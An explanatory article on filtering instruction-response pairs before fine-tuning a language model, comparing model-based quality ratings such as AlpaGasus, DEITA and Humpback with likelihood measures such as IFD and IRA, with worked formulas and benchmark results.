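# Filtering instruction-response pairs before fine-tuning: quality scores versus checks that instruction and response match

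## Instruction-response pairs and what goes wrong in them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. After pre-training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore train it further on instruction-response pairs, each made of a request and the answer the model should give. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning. Public collections now run to about a million pairs, and audits find that many are faulty. Filtering means discarding some pairs before fine-tuning. Some filters keep pairs that a model rates highly, while others keep pairs in which the instruction and response each help a model predict the other.

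### How a model learns from a pair

Take an instruction x and a response y of T tokens. The model reads x, then predicts the response one token at a time, each time seeing the correct earlier tokens. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, gives the standard loss as a sum over the response:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

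The loss leaves out the instruction tokens, so it does not penalize the model for failing to predict them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained their models this way. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, got the same effect by setting the prompt's loss weight to zero.

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per token, and perplexity is its exponential. Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response is "It is Canberra", with each word counted as one token. The model gives the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.92, 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.51, so the perplexity is 1.67. Roughly, the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.67 equally likely words. If "Sydney" replaces "Canberra", with a probability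 of 0.075, the cross-entropy rises to 1.20 and the perplexity doubles to 3.33.

Training would still push the model towards "Sydney" if that were the word in the pair. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the response, and as Jiang points out, this kind of fine-tuning gives the model no feedback on undesirable outputs. Whoever assembles the data therefore has to catch the bad pairs before training.

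### Where pairs come from

The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) sorts the ways of building a dataset into manual annotation, distillation from other models and self-improvement. Manual annotation produces good pairs, but slowly. Jiang describes the Dolly dataset, for which employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 pairs under a rule against copying from the web or from generative AI. Checking and revising existing pairs is also slow, taking 129 person-days for about 6,000 pairs in *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

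Models write pairs far faster than people do. Wang and colleagues started from 175 human-written tasks and had GPT-3 produce about 52,000 new instructions with 82,000 worked examples. The Alpaca dataset used the same method with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and its 52,000 pairs are now the usual data for testing filters.

Web text is another source of pairs. In instruction backtranslation, the method of Li and colleagues, a model takes a passage that a person wrote for some other purpose and predicts an instruction that the passage would answer well. This reverses the usual risk, because the response may be sound but not fit the predicted instruction. Jiang adds that web documents often include off-topic content or phrasing ill suited to an answer.

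### Four defects

One Alpaca pair has a wrong answer. The instruction asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The response correctly adds the numbers to 34 and divides by 5, but gives 6.4 instead of 6.8. The example is one of many in *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of errors in instruction data.

Some responses are good answers to a different question. For example, a user asks for the average of some numbers, and the response gives code for calculating averages. The code may run perfectly, but the user wanted the average itself.

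Some instructions are so vague that many answers fit. Another Alpaca pair asks for ten fruits sorted into three categories without naming the categories, and the response invents them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such pairs as errors because a model should ask for the missing information, and training on these pairs teaches it to make something up.

A response can match its instruction when it should have been a refusal. For example, the instruction asks how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed, and the response explains clearly and accurately how to pick the lock. *DONKII* leaves safety out of its taxonomy on the grounds that safety needs specialised treatment. Liu and colleagues treat safety as a red line and cap the score of any response that breaches it at 40 out of 100, however well written it is.

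Human audits found faults in close to half of the pairs in early model-written datasets. *Self-Instruct* reports that one author checked 200 of its instances and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Every field was valid in 54% of the instances. *Under the Surface* (2024), an audit of 200 random samples from each of four model-written datasets, gives an error rate near 50% for the same data and for a similar set called Unnatural Instructions. Errors were more frequent where the question had one specific answer. For Alpaca, 17 language experts working with Liu and colleagues found deficiencies in 46.8% of the roughly 6,000 pairs they read. They applied a broad standard, with nine criteria that include richness and warmth as well as correctness.

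Recent collections look cleaner, although the evidence is weaker because a model did the rating. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to grade two large public datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. It labelled about 11% of Tulu's prompts and 9% of SmolTalk's "poor" or "very poor". These grades measure the clarity of the prompt, not the correctness of the answer. They also depend on the grader. On samples of 30,000 from each dataset, a Qwen model gave the grade "excellent" far more often than the Llama model did. A separate safety classifier passed 97% of Tulu and 99% of SmolTalk.

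*Under the Surface* includes an experiment that gave half of 10,000 human-written pairs deliberately wrong outputs. For one dataset, Super-Natural Instructions, a model trained on the corrupted version did worse than one trained on the clean version. Yet training GPT-3 on the *Self-Instruct* data, including its faulty pairs, raised its score for word overlap with reference answers on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the faulty pairs were still in the right format or partly correct, and so still taught the model something. A filter that removes imperfect pairs can therefore discard useful training data along with harmful errors, and only training a model on the filtered data can show whether the filter helps overall.

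### Which defects a filter could catch

A quality rating and a consistency check look at different properties of a pair, so in principle they have different blind spots.

| Defect | Quality rating | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Yes, if the rater can work out the right one | Weakly |
| Good answer to another question | Yes, if the rater compares the two halves | Yes |
| Vague instruction | Yes, if the rating covers the instruction | Yes, but it also flags good open-ended requests |
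| Fitting answer to a request that should be refused | Only if the criteria include safety | No |

Consistency is a poor guide to truth because a wrong answer usually fits its question. Anyone reading "the mean of these numbers is 6.4" can reconstruct the request exactly, even if 6.4 is wrong. Predicting the response from the instruction works a little better, since a wrong word tends to be improbable, but one wrong word has less effect on the score of a longer response. "Sydney" doubled the perplexity of a three-token response, but the same substitution would raise the perplexity of a 100-token response by about 2%. The lock-picking guide easily passes any consistency test because it matches its request. Prediction can flag a vague request, since no particular response to it is likely, but it would also flag "Write a poem about the sea", which is a good instruction that many different poems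 could satisfy.

A quality rating could in principle reflect every kind of fault in the table, but in practice the rater detects only faults that it knows enough to recognize and that its criteria mention. It may still give a high score to a fluent answer to the wrong question.

*DONKII* partly tests consistency checks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models on data with known errors and ranked the pairs by how little probability the model gave the response tokens over the course of training. They measured the ranking by average precision, which is high when the faulty pairs come first. A random order scores roughly the share of faulty pairs. On Alpaca, the best ranking scored 72% for underspecified requests, against 48% at random, and 63% against 37% for outputs that did not do what the instruction asked. Factual and arithmetical errors scored 56% against 30%, better than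 the dilution argument suggests, perhaps because Alpaca's responses are short. Each of these categories had only 13 or 14 cases, so the numbers are rough. For the largest category, 77 pairs with noise such as leftover placeholder text, the ranking did no better than chance.

The same study shows that tests on artificial errors can overstate how well a method detects natural ones. On a dataset with planted errors, such as responses swapped between pairs, average precision reached 84%, against 50% at random. Across all the natural errors in Alpaca, the best result was 55%, against 45% at random.

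### The options and the control

Developers can train on a large set of candidate pairs unfiltered, or filter them first by score or by mutual consistency. A score-based filter has a rating model or reward model (a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer) grade each pair, then keeps the pairs above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A mutual-consistency filter keeps the pairs whose instruction and response best predict each other, judged by a model's probabilities or by trying to reconstruct one from the other. *MAIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three options directly.

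Any filter changes both which pairs the model sees and how many. *MAIN* keeps 16,800 of 502,000 candidates. If a model trained on the smaller set does better, the filter may have chosen well, or the extra pairs may have been useless and any 16,800 would have worked. If it does worse, the filter may have chosen badly, or the model may have had too little data. Training another model on a random subset of 16,800 separates these explanations. The difference in performance between the filtered and random subsets is the effect of selection, and the difference between the random subset and the full set is the effect of size.

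A comparison by Djuhera and colleagues lacks that control, which makes it hard to interpret. They took samples of about 100,000 pairs each from Tulu and SmolTalk and kept the top-rated pairs from both, about 80,000 in all. A Llama model trained on the selected pairs scored 64.4% on an instruction-following test, compared with 66.0% and 65.7% for the two larger samples. The selected set was smaller, mixed two sources and had a different balance of tasks, so the lower score alone is not evidence that the ratings are poor.

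A single random sample can also be unusually good or bad by chance. *Under the Surface* compares datasets by drawing three random samples of 10,000 pairs from each, fine-tuning separately on each sample, and averaging the results. The same method suits the control for a filter. Reporting the number of tokens also helps, since a filter that favours long responses gives the model more text to learn from even when the number of pairs is equal.

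### How researchers score the trained models

In AlpacaEval, the tested model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model, which is text-davinci-003 in the earlier filtering studies. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer, so 50% means parity. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so small differences between filters may be due to chance. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences roughly matched those of human evaluators. However, judges tend to favour longer answers and can prefer false ones. The later AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate to correct for the preference for length.

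IFEval uses short programs instead of a judge to check whether a response meets requirements in the prompt, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program strips simple formatting marks or removes the first or last line, so an opening like "Sure, here is the letter" need not cause a failure. Both strict and loose scores can be counted by prompt, where the model must meet every requirement in a prompt, or by instruction, where each requirement counts separately. If a model meets both requirements in one prompt and two of three in another, it scores 50% by prompt and 80% by instruction. Papers that report a single IFEval score do not always use the same one of these four. None of the four measures whether the content is true or useful.

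Attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, a defect that both of these benchmarks largely miss. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, sometimes disguised to get past its training, and a person or a classifier decides whether each response complies. A model that complies with 12 of 200 requests has a rate of 6%, and lower is safer. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so the rate means little without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

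## Filtering by a model's quality rating

To filter by score, a developer chooses a model as the rater, writes a prompt that tells it what to grade, and has it score every candidate pair. The developer then fine-tunes on the pairs that meet a chosen cut-off. Developers usually apply simple rules first, to remove plainly broken pairs without paying for model ratings. *LegalOne* (2026), a project to build legal reasoning models, used such rules to remove truncated responses, duplicates and text that mixed too much Chinese with English before a model rated any pairs.

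### Choosing the rater

A developer can make a rater by fine-tuning a model on seed data, the small set of trusted human-written pairs. Li and colleagues did this for Humpback, the model they trained by instruction backtranslation. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model on 3,200 seed pairs, then prompted it to grade candidate pairs. This method needs no stronger model, but the rater may grade badly because it was fine-tuned to answer requests, not to grade answers.

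Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, offer a possible remedy. They have a model grade its own responses alongside trusted reference answers, adjust each grade by how close the response is in meaning to the reference, and train a judge on the adjusted grades. The trained judge needs no reference answer, and its scores tracked GPT-4's more closely than did those of judges trained on GPT-4's ratings. Ye and Ng used it to withhold poor answers from users but did not try it on training data.

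A strong general model can grade pairs without any further training. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 Alpaca pairs. Cost becomes a problem with larger pools. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paid for ChatGPT to grade only 50,000 of their 300,000 pairs.

They therefore trained a cheaper scorer for DEITA, their family of fine-tuned models. They took 2,000 Alpaca pairs and had ChatGPT improve each response five times in a row, adding depth, detail or creativity. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in one prompt, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the scores. Grading the versions together distinguished them better than grading them singly. For a request to name a book about a political movement of the 1940s, ChatGPT gave four versions of the response 4.5 out of 5 each when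 it graded them singly, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it graded them together.

A reward model is another kind of trained scorer, and its scores have no fixed upper or lower limit. Djuhera and colleagues used one to score the single-exchange pairs in Tulu. Their reward-scoring tool could not handle longer conversations, so they had a Llama model grade those from 0 to 5. Almost all maths and coding pairs received rewards above zero, mostly between 1 and 3, while the rewards for advice, brainstorming and creative writing had long tails reaching down to −12. A single threshold for the whole dataset would therefore leave mostly maths and coding pairs. Ranking pairs within each category would avoid that.

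The rater does not need to be large. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes classifiers that use a small model's internal representations. Fine-tuning on the pairs the classifiers ranked highest worked about as well as using rankings from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and both usually beat random selection.

### Writing the rating prompt

*AlpaGasus* uses a short prompt containing the instruction, any accompanying input and the response. ChatGPT scores the response from 0 to 5 on one quality named in the prompt, which was accuracy in the main experiments. It gives the score on the first line and explains it afterwards.

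Li and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that describes each point on a 5-point scale and requires brief reasoning before the score. A response gets 1 if it is incomplete, off-topic or contains promotional text. It gets 3 if it is helpful but reads like an excerpt from a blog post or web page, and 5 if it reads like an expert answer that an AI assistant wrote for this user. The scale suits web text, where relevance and tone are the usual problems. But none of the five descriptions covers factual accuracy or whether the request should have been refused, so the scale gives little basis for marking down a fluent falsehood or a clear guide to picking a lock.

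A prompt can also ask for several scores. *LegalOne* has a model rate each example from 1 to 10 on several qualities and discards examples whose overall score or any single score is below 7, so good presentation cannot make up for bad reasoning.

A finer rating scale gives the developer more possible cutoffs. ChatGPT graded Alpaca in half points, whereas Claude 2 used only whole points on the same scale. Chen and colleagues suggest a wider scale for that reason. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which examined judges whose scores guide further training, found that finer ratings often improved the trained model, even though the individual judgments did not become consistently more accurate. It also found that grading several responses in one call saved money but generally made the judgments worse. This conflicts with the DEITA experience of grading versions side by side,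 so it is worth testing both methods on a small sample.

Some ratings will be unusable. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) reused the Humpback prompt with a Llama 2 model tuned on seed data. Only 88% of the model's outputs contained a valid score from 1 to 5. The researchers also sampled the outputs with some randomness, so the same pair could get a different score on a second run.

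### Setting the cut-off

A developer can keep every pair that meets a score threshold, however many that leaves, or use a top-k rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring pairs even if some of them score poorly. Either way, the developer should look at the distribution of scores first, because raters tend to give many pairs the same score. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 from a histogram, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 Alpaca pairs (18%). Lowering it to 4.0 kept about 39,000 (75%), and the model trained on this larger selection was only about as good as one trained on all the pairs.

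A threshold that suits one rater may be useless with another. *Bagpiper* (2026), a study of audio tasks, kept examples with an average score above 3. With a Qwen model as the rater, this kept 75% of the pool. GPT-OSS-120B rated so generously that the same threshold kept every example; three quarters of its scores were 4.75 or higher. A strict cut-off can work with a generous rater. *DKL* (2026) had a Llama model rate question-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. This removed 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, including about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed.

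The highest-scoring pairs may also be near copies of each other. For DEITA, Liu and colleagues trained a second scorer to grade the complexity of the instruction, and multiplied the two scores:

$$s = q \times c$$

Here q is the quality of the response and c is the complexity of the instruction. They sorted the pool by s and worked down the list, skipping any pair too similar to one they already kept, until they had 6,000 pairs. They measured similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

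Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Chen and colleagues used keywords to find 718 coding pairs in Alpaca. Their filter kept 85 of them, but would have kept 127 at its average rate. They blame this loss for the filtered model's failure to improve at coding.

| Model | Rater | Candidates | Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | LLaMA tuned on seed data | 502,133 | Quality of 4.5 or more out of 5 | 41,821 (8.3%) |
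| AlpaGasus | ChatGPT | 52,002 | Accuracy of 4.5 or more out of 5 | 9,229 (17.7%) |
| DEITA | Trained LLaMA scorers | 300,000 | Top quality × complexity, skipping near copies | 6,000 (2%) |

The best number of pairs to keep has to be found by experiment. With AlpaGasus, 9,000 selected pairs gave better results than 6,000, which gave better results than 3,000. With DEITA, 3,000 pairs did about as well as the full 300,000, and performance rose at first as the selection grew, then fell. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that performance rose, fell and rose again as the training set grew from the top tenth of the ranking to the full ranking. Training on selections of two or three sizes is safer than relying on one cut-off.

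### Filtered, random and full data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the 9,229 selected pairs, on a random subset of the same size, and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged the model trained on the selected pairs better than both others on four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared answers from the 13B models trained on the selected pairs and on all of Alpaca. Over 160 prompts, they preferred the first model's answer 63 times and the second's 33 times, with 64 ties. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes on the selected pairs and 80 minutes on all of Alpaca.

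The results on standard benchmarks are more mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7B model scored 40.9% after training on the full set, 36.9% on the random subset and 38.8% on the selected pairs, so selection recovered about half of the loss from using less data. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, using less data lowered the score by 1.1 points and selection raised it by 1.9, so the filtered model scored higher than the one trained on the full set.

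ChatGPT looked much less effective as a rater in the DEITA experiments. Liu and colleagues used several methods to select 6,000 pairs from each of two pools, fine-tuned a 13B LLaMA model on each selection, and tested the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations out of 10. The stronger pool held 300,000 pairs from datasets used to train the best open models of the time, and the weaker one held 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly and similar sources.

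| How the 6,000 pairs were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's quality scores, from 50,000 pairs | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained quality scorer, from 50,000 pairs | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Fine-tuning on the pairs ChatGPT rated highest worked worse than fine-tuning on random pairs in both pools. Noise in the scores is a likely cause. The trained scorer did better, but in the stronger pool it beat random selection only when it chose 6,000 pairs from all 300,000. Choosing 6,000 from 50,000 means keeping 12% instead of 2%, which makes the filter much less selective. In the weaker pool, taking the longest responses worked about as well as the trained scorer.

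Adding the complexity score and the similarity check raised the result on the stronger pool to 6.46. Human graders preferred answers from the model trained with this full method on 34% of 100 prompts, and answers from the random-data model on 23%. The quality rating is only part of the full method. In a separate test that held quality and complexity roughly constant, the similarity check alone raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17.

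Rating filters are still in use, at much larger scale. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-response pairs. They used Flow Judge, a rater with only 3.8 billion parameters, to score the pairs from 1 (off-topic) to 5 (answers the request with nothing vague, repetitive or superfluous), and kept those that scored at least 4. Models trained on the filtered pairs performed better overall than models trained without filtering, most clearly on AlpacaEval. The models were trained from scratch on these pairs, so the benefit may differ in ordinary fine-tuning.

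Filtering also helped in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), where the training examples were records of a model carrying out tasks on websites. A model trained on all 2,999 records completed 37.0% of 381 test tasks. Training on only the 2,322 records that a judge had accepted raised this to 41.5%, or about 17 more tasks. This judge decided whether each task had succeeded, which is a more definite question than how good a chat response is.

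### Humpback

Li and colleagues took their 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They used only the English responses that people had ranked best among the replies to a conversation's first message. They fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA on these pairs: a reverse model that writes an instruction for a given response, and a forward model that responds to an instruction.

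The candidate responses came from ClueWeb, a large crawl of web pages. The researchers split each page into passages, one under each heading. They removed passages that repeated sentences, had fewer than 600 or more than 3,000 characters, or had headings that looked like menus or advertisements. They sampled 502,133 of the remaining passages, and the reverse model wrote an instruction for each.

Filtering then took two rounds. The forward model rated every pair on the 5-point scale, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model again on the seed data plus the pairs that scored at least 4.5. This improved forward model then rated all the candidates again. The second selection contained 41,821 pairs, whereas a threshold of 4 would have kept 195,043. The final model trained on the selected pairs and the seed data. The selected responses were slightly shorter than average (1,663 characters versus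 1,722), so the filter was not just selecting for length.

To test the effect of filtering, the researchers fine-tuned 7B models on increasing amounts of data and measured their win rates against text-davinci-003. The win rate rose steadily as they added curated pairs but did not improve as they added unfiltered candidates. Training on pairs that scored at least 4.5 gave better results than training on pairs that scored at least 4. The comparison covers filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size, so the unfiltered sets serve as a random baseline.

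The large gains came from combining seed data with curated web pairs. When the models trained on web pairs alone, adding more unfiltered pairs left performance flat or made it worse. Adding curated pairs helped, but no more than adding seed pairs did. The researchers also marked the source of each training example with an added sentence. For seed pairs, the sentence was a request to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and for web pairs, a request to answer with knowledge from web search. Using both sentences at test time gave a win rate of 66.5%, against 60.0% with no such sentences in training or testing, each with a standard error of about 3 points.

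The 65B version of Humpback reached a win rate of 83.7%. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant pairs, reached 71.8%, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked pairs, reached 62.7%. These models differ in more than how their data was filtered, so the scaling experiment is better evidence about the filter. Yang and colleagues later compared this kind of filter with a round-trip filter in *MAIN*.

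### How accurate the Humpback raters were

Li and colleagues also checked the raters against human judgment. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs as high or low quality, rating 50 of them (20%) high. The model tuned only on seed data had a recall, the share of good pairs that a rater keeps, of 0.09, so it kept 4 or 5 of the 50. Its precision, the share of kept pairs that are good, was 0.44, so it must have kept about 10 pairs.

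| Rater | Precision | Recall | Pairs kept | Good pairs kept | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA tuned on seed data | 0.44 | 0.09 | About 10 | 4 or 5 | 35.71% ± 3.02 |
| LLaMA retrained after round one | 0.52 | 0.44 | About 42 | 22 | 37.70% ± 3.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | About 52 | 46 | 41.04% ± 3.11 |

Random selection would have a precision of 0.20, so even the weakest rater more than doubled the share of good pairs. A larger pool would make up for its low recall. At the same rates, a pool of 500,000 would yield about 20,000 pairs, 9,000 of them good. The larger pool would not improve precision, because the number of bad pairs selected would grow in proportion.

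The retrained model kept 17% of the 250 test pairs but only 8.3% of the web candidates, which suggests that good pairs were rarer among the web candidates. If so, the researcher might have labelled more than half of the pairs in Humpback's final selection as low quality. Training on this selection still improved the model, which fits the earlier evidence that imperfect pairs can be useful.

The win rates come from 7B models that each trained on 100 pairs chosen by one rater. They rise with the rater's accuracy, and Li and colleagues take this to explain why repeated rounds help. But the figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and the 5.3-point gap between the weakest rater and GPT-4 is only about 1.2 times its standard error if the results are independent. The gap between the two LLaMA raters is 2 points. The test shows clearly that the second rater was better at finding good pairs,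 but it is weak evidence that this made the trained model better.

### Repairing pairs instead of discarding them

A bad pair can contain useful material. Nguyen and colleagues applied the Humpback method to passages from Dolma, an open collection of web text, and added a step in which Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote the response. They gave the model the instruction and the web text, and asked for a direct, well-organised answer that copied from the text where possible and avoided new facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on equal numbers of pairs and measured win rates against text-davinci-003.

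| Treatment of the web pairs | 7B model, 12,800 pairs | 70B model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Rewriting only | 73.44% | 90.52% |
| Filtering, then rewriting | 74.38% | 91.74% |

The table has no row for pairs with neither step, so it doesn't show how much filtering or rewriting improves raw web pairs. Adding filtering to rewriting raises the score by 0.9 points at 7B and 1.2 at 70B, but with 805 prompts, both differences could be due to chance. Rewriting alone beats filtering alone by 1.7 points at 7B, which is also a small difference, and by 3.1 at 70B, which is less likely to be due to chance.

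One pair that scored 1 shows how repair can work. The instruction asks when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether anyone recorded the concerts. The web text begins with a notice about a tag archive and congratulations to the conductor Bernard Haitink. The answer comes further down: Georg Solti led the tour in November 1990, and it produced two recordings. A filter would discard the whole pair. The rewriting model moved the answer to the top and dropped the archive notice, although it left in an irrelevant paragraph about Haitink. Without the web text, the same model dated the tour to 1971 and described different recordings, so the passage had supplied facts that the model lacked.

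Rewriting responses also takes fewer candidate pairs than filtering. Only 13.6% of the pairs in the pool scored 5, so collecting 51,200 of them by filtering takes about 376,000 candidates, whereas rewriting can use almost any pair. However, rewriting requires generating a full response for each pair, and the model that does it has to be good. Rewrites by the 7B chat model, or by a Llama 2 model tuned only on seed data, led to lower win rates.

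Some of the gain may come from imitating a polished chat model. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer 25,600 instructions directly and compared these answers with rewritten web responses to the same instructions. The 70B model reached 87.6% when fine-tuned on the direct answers and 90.2% when fine-tuned on the rewrites, so the web text seemed to add something. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, which has a stronger reference model, that advantage almost vanished, at 17.8% against 17.9%. Filtering before rewriting no longer helped either, scoring 16.7% against 17.4% for rewriting alone.

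Rewriting has other drawbacks. One web text was a single sentence from Apple announcing that it had bought the music app Shazam. Although the prompt discouraged new facts, the model expanded the sentence into a long press release and added quotations from both companies' chief executives. On four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on filtered web text scored 0.1 to 4.2 points higher than models of the same size trained on unfiltered rewrites, at both sizes tested. There is therefore better evidence that rewriting improves how a model answers in conversation than that it makes the model more knowledgeable.

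## Filtering by how much the instruction predicts the response

A likelihood check needs only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of an existing response, whereas rating a pair requires a capable model and a well-written prompt. The developer gives the model the instruction followed by the response and records the probability of each response token. Most checks then repeat this without the instruction and compare the results. If the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, the two probably match.

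### Conditional perplexity

The simplest likelihood check is the perplexity of the response given the instruction, PPL(y | x), which is the exponential of the average loss per response token. It works well for choosing among several instructions for the same response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath*, had a LLaMA model write several candidate instructions for each response and kept the one that gave the response the lowest perplexity. With 13,500 responses from Super-Natural Instructions, this raised the trained model's word-overlap score on that dataset's test tasks from 40.3 to 45.0, compared with 44.0 for the original human-written instructions.

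Conditional perplexity is a worse guide to whether instruction and response match when the responses differ, because some are easier to predict than others whatever the instruction. An unusual surname raises the perplexity of a perfect answer, while an irrelevant answer gets a lower perplexity if it contains a stock phrase. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA on the Alpaca pairs with the highest conditional loss, and the resulting model did much worse than one trained on all of Alpaca.

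### IFD and IRA

Two other measures allow for the difficulty of the response itself. Let L(y) be the average loss per token when the model sees only the response, and L(y | x) the average loss when it also sees the instruction. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *From Quantity to Quality* introduced, is the ratio of the two losses:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

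In a follow-up, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used the same name for a ratio of perplexities:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = \exp\big(L(y \mid x) - L(y)\big)$$

Most later work uses the perplexity ratio, including Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, and Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*. Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FedDQC*, used the loss ratio when they tested IFD against their own measure, instruction-response alignment (IRA). IRA is a difference instead of a ratio:

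$$\text{IRA} = L(y) - L(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the responses in pairs A and B each have a loss of 2.5 nats per token without their instructions. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) With the instructions, the loss falls to 1.5 nats per token for A's response and 2.4 for B's.

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity without the instruction | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity with the instruction | 4.5 | 11.0 |
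| IFD, loss ratio | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| IFD, perplexity ratio | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| IRA | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A developer who selects the pairs with the highest IFD prefers B as the more difficult pair, while one who selects those with the highest IRA prefers A as the better match. The perplexity ratio equals exp(−IRA), so ranking a dataset by the ratio gives exactly the reverse order of ranking it by IRA.

The two versions of IFD can also disagree about which of two pairs is harder. Suppose the response in pair C has a loss of 0.5 nats per token alone and 0.2 with its instruction. C then looks easier than A by its loss ratio (0.40) but harder by its perplexity ratio (0.74). This happens because the loss ratio depends on the fraction of the loss that the instruction removes, while the perplexity ratio depends on the absolute reduction in nats per token. A developer comparing IFD results from two papers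 should therefore check which formula each one used.

IRA is closely related to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single pair, the corresponding quantity is pointwise mutual information:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = T \times \text{IRA}$$

If the model's probabilities were the true ones, the average of this quantity over all pairs would be the mutual information between instructions and responses. Du and colleagues print the IRA formula with the loss summed over all tokens rather than averaged, which would favour long responses. However, the scores in their plots run only from about 0 to 4, which suggests that they averaged the loss in practice.

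### Why IFD selection keeps the weaker matches

Li and colleagues reason that a language model has already learned most of its knowledge in pre-training and mainly needs to learn to follow instructions. The model therefore has little to learn from a pair whose instruction already makes the response easy to predict. It has more to learn when the instruction barely helps it predict the response, because it has not yet learned how the two are connected.

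This argument fails if the instruction and response are unrelated, so IFD selection has a cutoff at 1. A value above 1 means that the response was harder to predict with the instruction than without it. Li and colleagues treat such pairs as mismatched and discard them, then keep the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of the rest. Both versions of IFD equal 1 exactly when the instruction makes no difference.

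The rule gives the most valued pairs scores close to those of the rejected ones. Fu and colleagues describe a response in which the instruction raises the log-probability of every token by only 0.01. Its IFD is 0.99, nearly the highest possible value, although no token depends much on the instruction. They also show that small changes in wording can move the score. In an Alpaca-style instruction that asks for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" makes the IFD drop sharply.

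They therefore proposed a version of IFD that counts only the tokens whose probabilities change most when the model sees the instruction. Their method also adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of each pair, and favours pairs whose scores stay high and stable. Models trained on the 5% of pairs it selected outscored models trained on the full data by up to 5.5 points on average over eight benchmarks.

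IFD partly measures how open-ended a request is, so the selected pairs differ from the rest in type of task as well as difficulty. In Alpaca, the 5% of pairs with the highest IFD often ask for stories, lists and explanations, while the 5% with the lowest often ask the model to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence. An edited sentence repeats most of the original, so the prompt already contains most of the response. After the opening lines of a story, the earlier text predicts the next words better than a short instruction does.

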